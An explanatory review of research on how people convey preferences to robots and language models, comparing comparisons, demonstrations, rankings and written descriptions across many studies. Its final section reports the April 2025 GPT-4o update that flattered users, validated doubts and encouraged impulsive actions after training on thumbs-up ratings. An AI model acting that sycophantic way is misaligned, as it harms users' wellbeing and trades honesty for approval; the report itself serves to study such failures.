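The coefficient shows that a penalty of 8 seconds is wrong, but a penalty of 100 seconds would score 1, the same as 12 seconds. The coefficient can reveal an error only if the ranking includes runs that the error affects.

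A person can also rank a mix of possible outcomes, which may expose an error in the reward that ranking single runs doesn't. Muslimani and colleagues describe a reward for a self-driving car that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes in 10% of trips and otherwise succeeds averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. Their ranking of the four options (a successful trip, staying parked, a crash and the risky policy) matches the reward's on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67. For staying parked to rank above the risky policy, the reward for a crash would have to be below −90.

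In the user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry agent. All of them could watch clips of 12 runs and see how an expert had supposedly ranked them. Participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart comparing the rankings. Their average workload rating on a seven-point scale fell from 3.2 without the coefficient to about 2 with it.

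Participants had the clips and the ranking in every condition, so seeing the behaviour can't explain the improvement. Most found it hard to work out how a set of numbers would rank the runs, and the coefficient did that for them. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own scoring rule, so it was correct by construction, whereas a person's ranking might contain mistakes. The study also didn't count the time a person would need to produce a ranking.

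*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the coefficient on the harder task of setting weights from scratch. In another 11-person study, practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of clips, 15 of which the participants could watch. After every change of weights, all participants saw the total reward each clip would receive, and six also saw the coefficient.

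Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The group without the coefficient had five people, and its standard error was also 20 percentage points, which means that one person's reward led to a landing almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

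Participants also had to reproduce someone else's preferences, so the study can't show whether seeing clips helps people discover their own. Tuning by hand remained slow even with the coefficient. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a computer learn the reward instead. The coefficient can't guide small adjustments, because it changes only when two runs swap places or become tied, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. The approximation gives each pair of runs a score between −1 and 1, based on the difference between their total rewards. The score is positive if the reward agrees with the person and negative if it disagrees. The computer then looks for the reward function with the highest average score. A wrong answer from the person can lower a pair's score only to −1, whereas in the usual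 Bradley-Terry method the penalty for disagreeing with an answer keeps growing as the difference between the total rewards grows. In three simulated tasks, the new method matched or outperformed the usual one.

Once the expert has compared the clips, a computer can do most of what the practitioners did by hand. But the user study assumed that the eight features covered everything the expert cared about. If the expert had also wanted a quiet landing and none of the features measured noise, no choice of weights could have expressed that preference, and someone would first have had to say that noise mattered.

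## Direct comparisons with robots and simulated agents

The most direct test of the claim is to convey the same wish to the same robot by each method and compare what the robot does. Hwang and colleagues ran such a test in simulated houses, using the robot from the midnight example.

### Three methods, one robot

The robot had 500 steps to find an object of a given type. Five weights governed its search, one each for saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. Hwang and colleagues drew new weights at random for every training run, then froze the policy. The methods could then differ only in the weights they inferred, which removes much of the random variation in comparisons between separately trained agents.

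Hwang and colleagues tested five wishes, each written as a short scenario. In one, the user is late for a meeting. In another, the robot's battery is low, and in a third, set at midnight, a child is asleep. They collected demonstrations and comparisons from real users but don't say how many took part.

The system searched for the weights that made the policy most likely to take the same actions as a demonstration. It used the Bradley-Terry formula to infer weights from choices between single runs. For the language method, ChatGPT received one instruction and definitions of the five objectives, then returned five weights.

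Hwang and colleagues also introduced group comparison, in which the user sees two sets of runs and says which set is better. The runs in a set come from similar weights, so one set might favour safety and the other speed. The system rules out the weights behind the losing set, asks about new sets, and then picks the most probable of the remaining weights. Showing several runs per set helps because a robot whose weights favour safety may still bump a chair by chance in a single run.

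They scored the results by cosine similarity and win rate. Cosine similarity measures how closely the proportions of the inferred weights match those of weights set by experts. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two sets give weight to entirely different objectives. For the win rate, people read a scenario and saw two runs, one made with the weights inferred for that scenario and one with the weights inferred for another. The win rate is the share of cases in which they preferred the run meant for the scenario, so guessing would give 0.5.

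| Method | Answers | Runs watched | Similarity to expert weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | none | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| Choices between single runs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Choices between single runs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | not tested |
| Choices between groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Choices between groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| One instruction, read by ChatGPT | 1 | none | 0.614 | 0.600 |

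With human judges, a one-sentence description did better than 50 comparisons between single runs, and 25 comparisons between groups of two runs did better than either. Comparisons between groups of five did slightly worse than the description. Every comparison method in the human test used 100 runs, so grouping reduced the number of answers judges had to give but not the number of runs they had to watch.

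The gaps are small. Hwang and colleagues report that groups of two beat ordinary comparisons by 17.8% in relative terms, which is 9.8 percentage points. Groups of two beat the sentence by 5 points, 0.650 to 0.600. Distinguishing those two scores with reasonable confidence takes about 700 independent judgments per method, and Hwang and colleagues don't report how many they collected.

All the win rates are also closer to chance than to a perfect score, perhaps partly because the robot behaved similarly under different weights. Runs averaged 51.9 steps when safety had four times the weight of every other objective, and 51.8 when saving time had that extra weight. The safety score fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. A judge comparing a run meant for the sleeping child with one meant for the late user would therefore often have seen two similar runs, however good the inferred weights were. Hwang and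 colleagues didn't report a win rate for the experts' own weights, which would have shown how high this robot could score.

### Why 50 comparisons did so badly

Similarity to the experts' weights did not improve between 10 and 50 comparisons. It was 0.369 after 10, 0.356 after 20 and 0.358 after 50, then rose to 0.505 after 100 and 0.587 after 200.

Hwang and colleagues also measured how concentrated the inferred weights were, using a version of the Gini index, a measure of inequality. Weights inferred from ordinary comparisons scored 0.800 every time. The standard Gini index gives that score when one of five objectives has all the weight, so the system seems to have put all the weight on a single objective, however many comparisons it received.

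The worked examples in the ChatGPT prompt, which came from six experts, suggest how badly a system could score by putting all its weight on one objective. A typical example gives the main objective a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. Compared with those weights, putting everything on the main objective would give a similarity of 0.95, and putting everything on any other would give 0.16. Picking an objective at random would average 0.32, not far below what the system achieved with 50 comparisons. Equal weights would score 0.71.

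If the experts' weights for the test scenarios looked like those in the prompt, the system learned almost nothing from 50 comparisons. A robot that used equal weights for every user would have matched the experts better than one using either the 50 comparisons or the sentence. Yet the sentence came second with human judges, which is a reason not to rely much on similarity to the experts.

The fitting method may be as much at fault as people's choices. The five weights must add up to 1, which can keep the difference in total reward between two runs small. When the differences are small, the fit improves almost in proportion to the weight on the objective that best explains the choices, so the best fit puts all the weight on that objective. A system that averaged over all plausible weights would have kept them more even until it had better evidence.

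Group comparison showed more runs per question, used sets that were meant to differ clearly, and had a different fitting procedure, so its lead over ordinary comparisons can't be attributed to any one of these changes. According to Hwang and colleagues' theory, each group needed five runs to keep the chance of a wrong verdict at 5%, but groups of two did better on both measures.

### A wish that was already in words

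The language method gave ChatGPT instructions that repeated the scenarios almost word for word, while people using the other methods had to turn the user's wish into choices or a demonstration. In the meeting scenario, the user is running late and needs to find an object quickly, and the instruction is the same text in the first person. The judges then read the same scenarios.

This gave language an advantage. It also removed the step where describing is expected to fail, since nobody had to put a wish of their own into words, notice what they had left out, or work out how much delay they would accept in exchange for silence. The result shows that a language model from 2023 could turn a clear written wish into usable weights, but not that an owner would have written the wish clearly.

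The prompt may have hurt ChatGPT's performance. As printed in the paper's supplement, it defines the fourth number in an answer as the weight for safety and the fifth as that for inspecting objects. In two of its six worked examples, the reasoning gives safety a weight of 0.6, but the answer puts the 0.6 in fifth place. Other examples use the fifth place for inspecting objects, as defined. When asked to reason step by step, ChatGPT scored 0.614 without the worked examples and 0.482 with them. If Hwang and colleagues used the prompt as printed, the contradiction could explain the lower score.

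A current language model would probably read the instructions better, though it would still have to guess how much delay silence is worth.

### Choosing what to show

Comparisons can also do much better than they did in that test if the system chooses its questions well. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varied only the choice of runs and surroundings, so it shows how much that choice affects the results.

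CRED searches for scenes in which people with different preferences would choose different routes. Suppose a delivery robot's shortest route follows a paved street. Nearly everyone will prefer that route to a longer one, whatever they think of asphalt, so the system learns little by asking about it. If the system changes the street's surface to asphalt in simulation, people who mind asphalt will choose the detour and the rest won't.

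1. The system keeps a set of reward weights that are plausible given the answers so far, and picks a few that differ strongly from each other.
2. It works out the best route under each of these, as if it were the person's true reward.
3. For every pair of routes, it calculates how much an answer is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the weights.
4. It repeats this in other versions of the scene, with different surfaces or objects in different places, and shows the person the most informative pair it has found.

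Tung and colleagues compared CRED with two other ways of choosing questions. One showed random movements in random scenes. The other, adapted from Christiano and colleagues, used the system's current best guess at the reward, with some random exploration. In simulations with ten artificial users, the rewards CRED learned had correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 with the true rewards in three tasks. The correlation for the best-guess method levelled off at around 0.6, and after about eight questions the method no longer found informative ones.

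Next, 25 people used all three methods, making six choices per task. In one task, a robot arm had to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads, and participants were told that crossing grass might use more energy.

| Way of choosing questions | Coffee task, median correlation | Delivery task, median correlation | Workload (lower is better) | Ease of choosing, out of 7 |
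|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random movements and scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

CRED's gains in accuracy were statistically significant, except for its gain over random movements in the coffee task. With the same number of answers from the same people, the median correlation in that task ranged from 0.51 to 0.97. "Learning from comparisons" therefore covers methods that work well and methods that hardly work, so testing a good prompt against badly chosen pairs will make descriptions look better than they are. The informative questions were also easier to answer. In one simulation, random movements did better than CRED's approach would suggest, but some never reached the goal, and people found them hard to interpret.

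As in most of these studies, the researchers gave participants a goal in words. For the delivery task, Tung and colleagues defined the true reward with penalties of 5 for distance on asphalt, 2 for distance on grass, 1 for overall length and 0.1 for distance on paving or concrete. Nobody told participants these ratios, so a participant who minded asphalt a little less would have lowered the score without making a mistake. The sentence "avoid asphalt" already named the surface with the largest penalty before the first choice, but Tung and colleagues didn't test a system that received it.

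### Nudges with an explanation

Language models can also interpret what someone says while correcting a robot. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *QuickLAP* with a simulated car and a robot arm. A driver approaching roadworks might nudge the steering wheel and say "Stay far from the cones!" The nudge shows how far to move, but it may also take the car further from a puddle, so the system can't tell from the movement alone whether the driver wanted to avoid the cones or the puddle.

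A language model reads the remark together with a summary of what the nudge changed. It marks the features the remark is about, suggests how much each weight should change, and reports how confident it is. The system combines this with the nudge. Under Abi Nader and colleagues' assumptions, each weight changes by

change = (Δ + μ/s) / (1/p + 1/s)

Δ is how much the nudge changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that the language model suggests. The number s is large when the language model is uncertain, and p is large when the remark seems to be about that feature, which lets the feature's weight change freely.

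Suppose the nudge increases the distance to both the cones and the puddle by 2, and p is 0.5. If the driver says nothing, s is effectively infinite and both weights rise by 2 × 0.5, or 1, so the car learns to avoid puddles even though the driver may not care about them. If the driver mentions the cones, p for the puddle might drop to 0.005, and its weight would rise by only 0.01. With a suggested change of 1.5 and s at 0.5, the weight for the cones would rise by (2 + 3) / (2 + 2), or 1.25. A vague "Stay away!" would lead the language model to mark both features and suggest a smaller change with less confidence.

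Abi Nader and colleagues report that this method reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with using nudges alone or combining nudges and words by simpler rules. In two user studies, participants found the system easier to understand and more collaborative, and preferred the behaviour it learned.

These results show what the words contributed to the corrections. "Stay far from the cones!" is a poor specification by itself because it gives no distance, but after a nudge it only has to identify which of several changes the driver meant. The driver could also see the cones and didn't need to foresee them. Because the results concern corrections, they don't show how well a remark would work compared with a set of pairwise comparisons.

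In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants saw a robot arm's current path beside a goal path and said what should change. The robot updated its reward after each remark. By the end of the sequence, it had learned the intended reward from their imprecise wording, while competing methods got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. This is good evidence that ordinary remarks can steer a robot, but it doesn't show how well people would manage without the goal path, when they would have to know for themselves what was wrong with the robot's current path.

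### Turning a named quality up or down

An owner who wants a walking robot to be quieter may not be able to say how softly it should step, but can easily ask it to step more softly. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) describes a system built around such requests. The user watches a run, asks for more or less of a named quality, and repeats this with each new run until satisfied.

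The system first has to learn what the words mean. Its developers rank recorded clips by each quality, for example from the softest step to the hardest. A network learns to score clips in a way that reproduces these rankings, using the Bradley-Terry formula with "is softer than" in place of "is better than". A second network then learns a reward function for any combination of target scores. About 200 labelled clips were enough for two qualities.

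When a user arrives, one version of the system uses binary search to find the level of softness they want. It starts in the middle of the range, and each answer of "softer" or "less soft" rules out half of the remaining levels. Finding one of ten levels takes three or four answers for each quality. When a person chooses the softer of two runs, the reason could be its softness, its shorter steps or something else, but naming the quality removes that uncertainty. The user can also move in either direction, whereas Wilde and colleagues' participants could only relax their rules.

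Guan and colleagues tested four simulated tasks: walking, lifting an object, changing lanes and moving like a snake. For each task, they picked 20 target behaviours at random and counted the answers needed to reach them, up to 500. The halving version reached 80% to 100% of the targets, depending on the task and on how the system represented the words. Successful attempts took an average of 2.5 to 6.4 answers. With pairwise comparisons, the system reached all the targets for walking and lane changing and 60% for lifting, but needed about 85 to 162 answers on average. It reached 5% of the targets for the snake.

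When Guan and colleagues required a match five to ten times more precise, success fell to 25–80% for the halving version and 5–35% for comparisons. The system also had trouble at the extremes, sometimes failing to produce the very soft movement an owner might ask for while the household is asleep.

The test suited the method well. Every target was a combination of the qualities the user could adjust, so no target required a quality the user couldn't name. The answers also appear to have come from a program. For the walking robot, the program measured softness by how fast the feet moved and landed, so it could always correctly report whether the target was softer than the current run. But a person might say a run wasn't soft enough when the problem was the length of the steps.

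The saving also depends on how many people use the system. For walking, each user saves about 80 answers, but the system needs 200 labelled clips. If labelling a clip takes about as much work as answering a question, it takes roughly three users to make up for the labelling. For a single owner with an unusual wish, the preparation could take more work than it saves.

### Reasons attached to choices

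People can also explain a choice after making it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats such an explanation as evidence that the unmentioned features didn't matter. If someone prefers a mushroom and mentions only its colour, the system infers that they would have made the same choice if the two mushrooms had swapped weights, and adds that imaginary comparison to its data. It can swap any combination of the unmentioned features, so k of them yield 2ᵏ − 1 imaginary comparisons. A person who names one feature out of six can therefore turn one answer into 32 comparisons, including the original.

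In the midnight example, the careful run scored 3 for time, 5 for exploration and 4 for safety, and the quick run scored 4, 2 and 1. Suppose the owner picks the careful run "because it was safer". The system then adds three comparisons in which the runs swap their scores for time, for exploration, or for both, and records the careful run as the winner of each. This is correct if the owner gives exploration a weight of 0.3 and safety 0.7. But if the owner mentioned only safety and gives exploration 0.7 and safety 0.3, the quick run wins by 3.8 to 2.6 when the exploration scores are swapped, so the system has added a comparison with the wrong answer. An owner who leaves something out of an explanation can therefore mislead the system more than one who gives no explanation.

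Peng and colleagues divided 36 people into three groups of 12. Everyone answered 30 questions about pairs of mushrooms that differed in colour, shape, smell and three other features. The first group only chose the better mushroom. The second also said which mushroom was better on each feature. The third did all this and also described in words which features mattered. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that the learned reward gave to the best mushroom.

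Rewards learned from the last group's answers became accurate after fewer pairs than rewards learned from choices alone. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as one would expect, since the system could then make the most swaps. In a separate test with flights, GPT-4 read what people in an earlier study had written about their preferences, such as wanting certain airlines, and picked out the features that mattered. Adding this information again helped, even though people's wording was untidy.

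The effort results are harder to interpret. People who judged every feature found the task more challenging and frustrating than people who only chose, and took longer. People who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase on any of these measures. The writing is unlikely to have made the work easier, since it gave them more to do. With only 12 people per group, the groups may have differed in patience or speed, and the study could have missed a real increase in effort.

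Peng and colleagues taught participants to read a reward function and calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so participants also didn't use their own preferences. A person who has just calculated a score from three numbers can easily name the features behind it. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that people can often name the features behind their own choices too.

### Results by study

The studies measured different things, so a higher number in one row doesn't mean a better method than a lower number in another.

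| Study | Task | What people saw | What people described | Number of answers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Finding objects in a simulated house | Single runs or groups of runs | A wish, in one instruction taken from the scenario | 50 choices between runs, 25 between groups of two, or 1 instruction | Win rate with human judges | 0.552 for runs, 0.650 for groups, 0.600 for the instruction |
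| Tung and colleagues | Carrying coffee, delivering food | Pairs of paths drawn on a scene | Nothing | 6 choices per task | Median correlation with the researchers' reward | 0.97 and 0.78 with CRED, 0.51 and 0.38 with the weakest method |
| Abi Nader and colleagues | Driving, moving a robot arm | The robot's current behaviour | The reason for a nudge | Nudges with remarks | Error in the learned reward | Over 70% lower than with nudges alone |
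| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | Moving a robot arm | The current path beside the goal path | What should change | One remark per stage | Reward achieved | System learned the intended reward by the end |
| Guan and colleagues | Walking, lifting, changing lanes, moving like a snake | The latest run (apparently judged by a program) | More or less of a named quality | 2.5 to 6.4 on average, against about 85 to 162 comparisons | Share of targets reached | 80% to 100%, against 5% to 100% with comparisons |
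| Peng and colleagues | Choosing mushrooms | Pairs of mushrooms | Which features mattered | 30 questions | Probability given to the best mushroom | Higher than with choices alone |

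## Direct comparisons and practice with language models

Judging examples is easier with a chatbot than with a robot, because a person can read an answer in seconds and reread it, whereas a robot's owner has to watch each run as it happens. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed answers from 21 language models. The median answer was 57 words long, which takes about 15 seconds to read. Judging is much harder when the output is a long record of an agent's work, or is persuasive but wrong. Language models also make describing behaviour easier, because a capable model can follow a paragraph of instructions directly, without anyone first converting it into feature weights or reward code.

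### Five minutes to explain a preference

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 people up to five minutes each to convey their views on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what an email address can look like. Each person used one method. GPT-4 used what each person had written to predict their answers to new cases, and the researchers compared these predictions with the person's own answers.

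| Method | What the person did | Kind of feedback | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Wrote a paragraph about their preferences | Description | All three |
| Labels from a pool | Said whether they would read existing articles, picked at random or for variety | Example judgments | Articles |
| Generated examples | Judged articles, situations or addresses that GPT-4 made up | Example judgments | All three |
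| Generated yes/no questions | Answered questions such as whether they enjoy articles about health | Descriptions | All three |
| Generated open questions | Answered questions such as what their hobbies are and why | Descriptions | All three |

Li and colleagues call the last three methods generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They scored each method by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, the method scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. A second score also accounted for how quickly a method collected useful information.

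Yes/no questions beat written prompts on all three topics, although the study had too few participants to establish a difference on the moral questions. For articles, open questions did significantly better than labelling articles from a pool. This contradicts the claim that examples are more reliable, even though the study tested on held-out choices, which tends to favour examples. The likely reason is that a few sentences about a person's hobbies and dislikes bear on many articles, while GPT-4 can infer little about their interest in politics from a "yes" to one article about yoga.

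For email addresses, by contrast, only generated examples did significantly better than giving GPT-4 no information about the person, and written prompts did slightly worse than no information. Li and colleagues say this could be noise, but they also noticed that some participants wrote rules they didn't follow. One wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk", then accepted user@domain.edu.

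A rule like that can make predictions worse than giving no rule. Suppose that GPT-4, with no information about this participant, gives the .edu address an 85% chance of being accepted. With the rule, it gives 5%, so its score on that address falls by 0.80. If the rule also raises its score on ten other addresses from 0.85 to 0.90, the total gain is only 0.50, which is less than the loss.

Li and colleagues suggest that users may not clearly and fully understand their own preferences, but this case is better evidence that people leave things out of descriptions than that they don't know what they want. The participant may have forgotten about universities. The instructions for the email task used username@cs.stanford.edu to explain the parts of an address, so the participant had probably seen an .edu address a few minutes before leaving it out. Asking "Are any other endings acceptable?" might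 have been enough to correct the rule.

In text, an example can also be hard to tell from a description. One yes/no question was whether it is ethical to steal bread for a starving child, and one generated example was about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed one's family. Both describe a situation in a sentence, so the moral questions are weak evidence about which kind of feedback is better. People who judged examples could also add comments. One participant accepted an address but added that "example.com" looked a bit weird, which gave GPT-4 a reason as well as a verdict.

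Participants generally found GATE less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they judged examples or answered yes/no questions. Because people can form preferences while answering questions, Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed anyone's views. About the same share of people said yes to each test question after GATE as after writing a prompt. GPT-4 therefore probably didn't push people in a common direction, though this check would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

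### Correcting what the system infers

GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions, so the results partly reflect what a 2023 model could do. A newer model would probably ask better questions, but it would also learn more from a written paragraph, so the advantage of asking questions could grow or shrink.

Later systems have tried more structured questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses as a baseline a language model that asks one question at a time and offers a scale for the answer, such as 1 for a brief overview and 5 for a very detailed one. The questions cover only how people want information presented. A labelled scale gives people definite options to choose from, unlike a blank prompt box.

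In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) start from choices and then ask people to correct what the system infers from them. Like Peng and colleagues, they want to find the reason behind a choice. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, a person would guess that the student likes small classes. Under a standard Bradley-Terry model, it would be just as plausible that the student likes names that come early in the alphabet.

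Their method has four steps.

1. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses these reasons into a short list of qualities, such as emotional depth in films.
2. A person chooses between two options.
3. The system states in words what it would infer from the choice, for example that the person loves emotional films. In one version, the person keeps or removes each inference. In another, they can change it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love".
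4. After many choices, the system looks for weights that explain the choices and also stay close to the corrected inferences.

For the last step, the system finds the weights θ that minimise

−Σ log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is small when the weights make the person's choices probable under the Bradley-Terry model. The second penalizes extreme weights. In the third, θ̄ is the set of weights suggested by the corrected inferences, and μ sets how much those corrections count. If μ is 0, the system learns from the choices alone.

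Suppose emotional depth comes up in four choices, and the system infers values of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 for it. If the person keeps all four inferences, the suggested weight is their average, 0.6. If the person removes the last two because they picked those films for the actors, the system counts them as 0 and the average falls to 0.4 (before a rescaling step).

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Limiting the model to the named qualities improved its predictions of held-out choices, and people's corrections improved them further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles and considered their predictions more accurate. This is good evidence that words add information to choices, although the participants didn't have to name the qualities themselves.

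### What people say matters and what they rate highly

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* uses comparisons partly on the grounds that they can reveal preferences people find hard to put into words. In that 2026 study, 20 people each compared 600 pairs of app screens, which took 2.5 to 4 hours, or 15 to 24 seconds per pair. The owner of a new app is unlikely to spend that long, so it matters how much people could have described their preferences directly.

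Chen and colleagues studied this question using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 people they studied first rated how important seven qualities of AI answers, such as being factual or creative, were to them. They then wrote their own prompts, saw up to four models' answers to each, and rated the answers from 1 to 100. As in the camera study, people tended to rate every quality as important. The average importance was 89.6 out of 100 for helpfulness, 88.7 for being factual and 86.8 for fluency. Chen and colleagues therefore looked mainly at which qualities each person rated above their own average.

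They measured the qualities in several ways, and the results depended on the measure. People who gave a quality high priority didn't favour answers that scored higher on a feature computed from the answer's text and meant to match that quality, but they did favour answers from models that other participants considered strong on it.

A weak match between stated priorities and ratings doesn't necessarily mean that people lack insight into what they want. A program that counts words or positive expressions may not capture what a reader means by "informative". The measure based on other people's opinions comes closer to that meaning, but it describes a model's answers in general, not the particular answer someone rated.

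The survey also didn't ask about length, formatting or refusal language, which were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the features meant to match the seven qualities. People who asked for shorter answers in comments after their conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the request came from an earlier conversation. People could therefore describe a concrete preference that carried over to new answers, at least after they had seen some.

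Even so, information about an individual raised the accuracy of predicting held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer raised it by 1.11. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer, which isn't much to learn from. But Chen and colleagues report that *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 of the participants two years later, also found only marginal gains from training on one person's preferences instead of everyone's. They also describe a 2025 study in which 60 readers each compared 100 pairs of creative texts, and the readers' stated tastes were of limited use in modelling their choices.

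A smaller experiment was more encouraging for example judgments. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each compared 15 pairs of answers, and a system used their choices to adapt new answers from GPT-4o. The volunteers preferred the adapted answers 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Some of this preference may have come from changes that most people would like. The researchers could have tested this by giving each volunteer answers adapted to somebody else, or answers based on a sentence the volunteer had written.

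### Writing rules with the public

AI companies train models using both people's judgments of examples and their descriptions of behaviour. Their reports can show how the two methods work together and reveal failures that a short experiment would miss. But companies choose what to publish and often change several things at once. None of the reports below describes an experiment in which the company randomly assigned people to describe or judge the same behaviour, then compared the resulting models.

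*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The project used Anthropic's existing method, Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges responses by a list of written principles, called a constitution, and training favours the responses the model prefers. This time, 1,002 US adults supplied the principles by proposing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes on them.

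To select statements that different camps could accept, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, while one with 98% and 50% scores 0.49. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so both would have been excluded, the first only narrowly.

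People needed help to write useful rules. In pilot runs without sample statements, participants were often confused and made proposals outside the project's scope, so the researchers supplied 21 samples. They also removed some proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect. One was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no way to do. As with the warehouse robot, people find it harder to describe what a system should do when they don't know what it can do.

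The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Both models learned from descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show whether people's ratings would have worked better. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles. On contentious topics, the model trained on the public's principles tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. The voters couldn't have seen this when they voted, since the model didn't exist yet. Showing it to them afterwards would have tested whether it was what they meant.

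### From rankings to rules

OpenAI worked in the other direction, from judged examples to rules. Its rules are in the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as background values and explicit rules that the company revises in response to deployment and feedback. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who hadn't read the Model Spec, ranked four answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

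The 80% agreement reflects more than the written rules. OpenAI notes that the document leaves a lot open to interpretation and that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences. The model may have filled the gaps with what people usually like, which would raise the agreement.

OpenAI then used the disagreements to propose changes to the rules, but it didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It also notes that the participants judged individual answers without weighing wider consequences. Someone might reasonably prefer a persuasive political answer in one conversation and still object to a rule that allowed mass manipulation. Flanigan and Si's result applies here too, because people care partly about a rule's effects across many cases.

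The same project collected written criteria. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria into rubrics, or lists of things an answer should do or avoid. Some criteria were unusable, such as one that asked the model to "be neutral and take a position on one side". Others were clear but conflicted with each other, such as avoiding religious commentary on polygyny in Senegal and including the Islamic context.

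A criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 8 on average has a weight of 8 × 2 = 16, while one that a single person wrote and rated at 10 has a weight of 10. The system scores an answer by adding up the weights of the criteria the answer meets and dividing by the highest achievable total.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics with 982 people on new answers to 140 prompts. When two answers had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The rubrics matched the crowd's overall ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. A shorter version, with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, did just as well.

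These two figures can both be right because people disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of raters agree with the crowd's order on each pair. A score that matches the crowd on 75% of pairs would match a single rater on 60% of them (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). Even a score that always matched the crowd would reach only 70%. Much of the gap between 60% and 100% may therefore come from disagreement between people rather than bad criteria.

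Hitzig and colleagues didn't test whether a rubric makes raters agree more. That would require two groups to judge the same answers, one with the rubric and one without. Higher agreement alone wouldn't show that the rubric helped, because raters might just be applying its author's priorities. In a small experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), with nine people per condition, changing only the wording of the question changed the preferences people gave. A rubric is much longer than a question, so it could have a larger effect.

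### When users liked the wrong behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

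The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can sincerely like each reassuring answer and still be worse off after a month of them, which ratings of single answers don't capture.

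This is a real case of example judgments conflicting with a description, because the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI changed the model's use of memory and newer data in the same update, so nobody can say how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI also doesn't report asking the users who liked the new model whether they wanted one that agreed with them more, which would have shown whether those users held conflicting preferences themselves or only disagreed with OpenAI.

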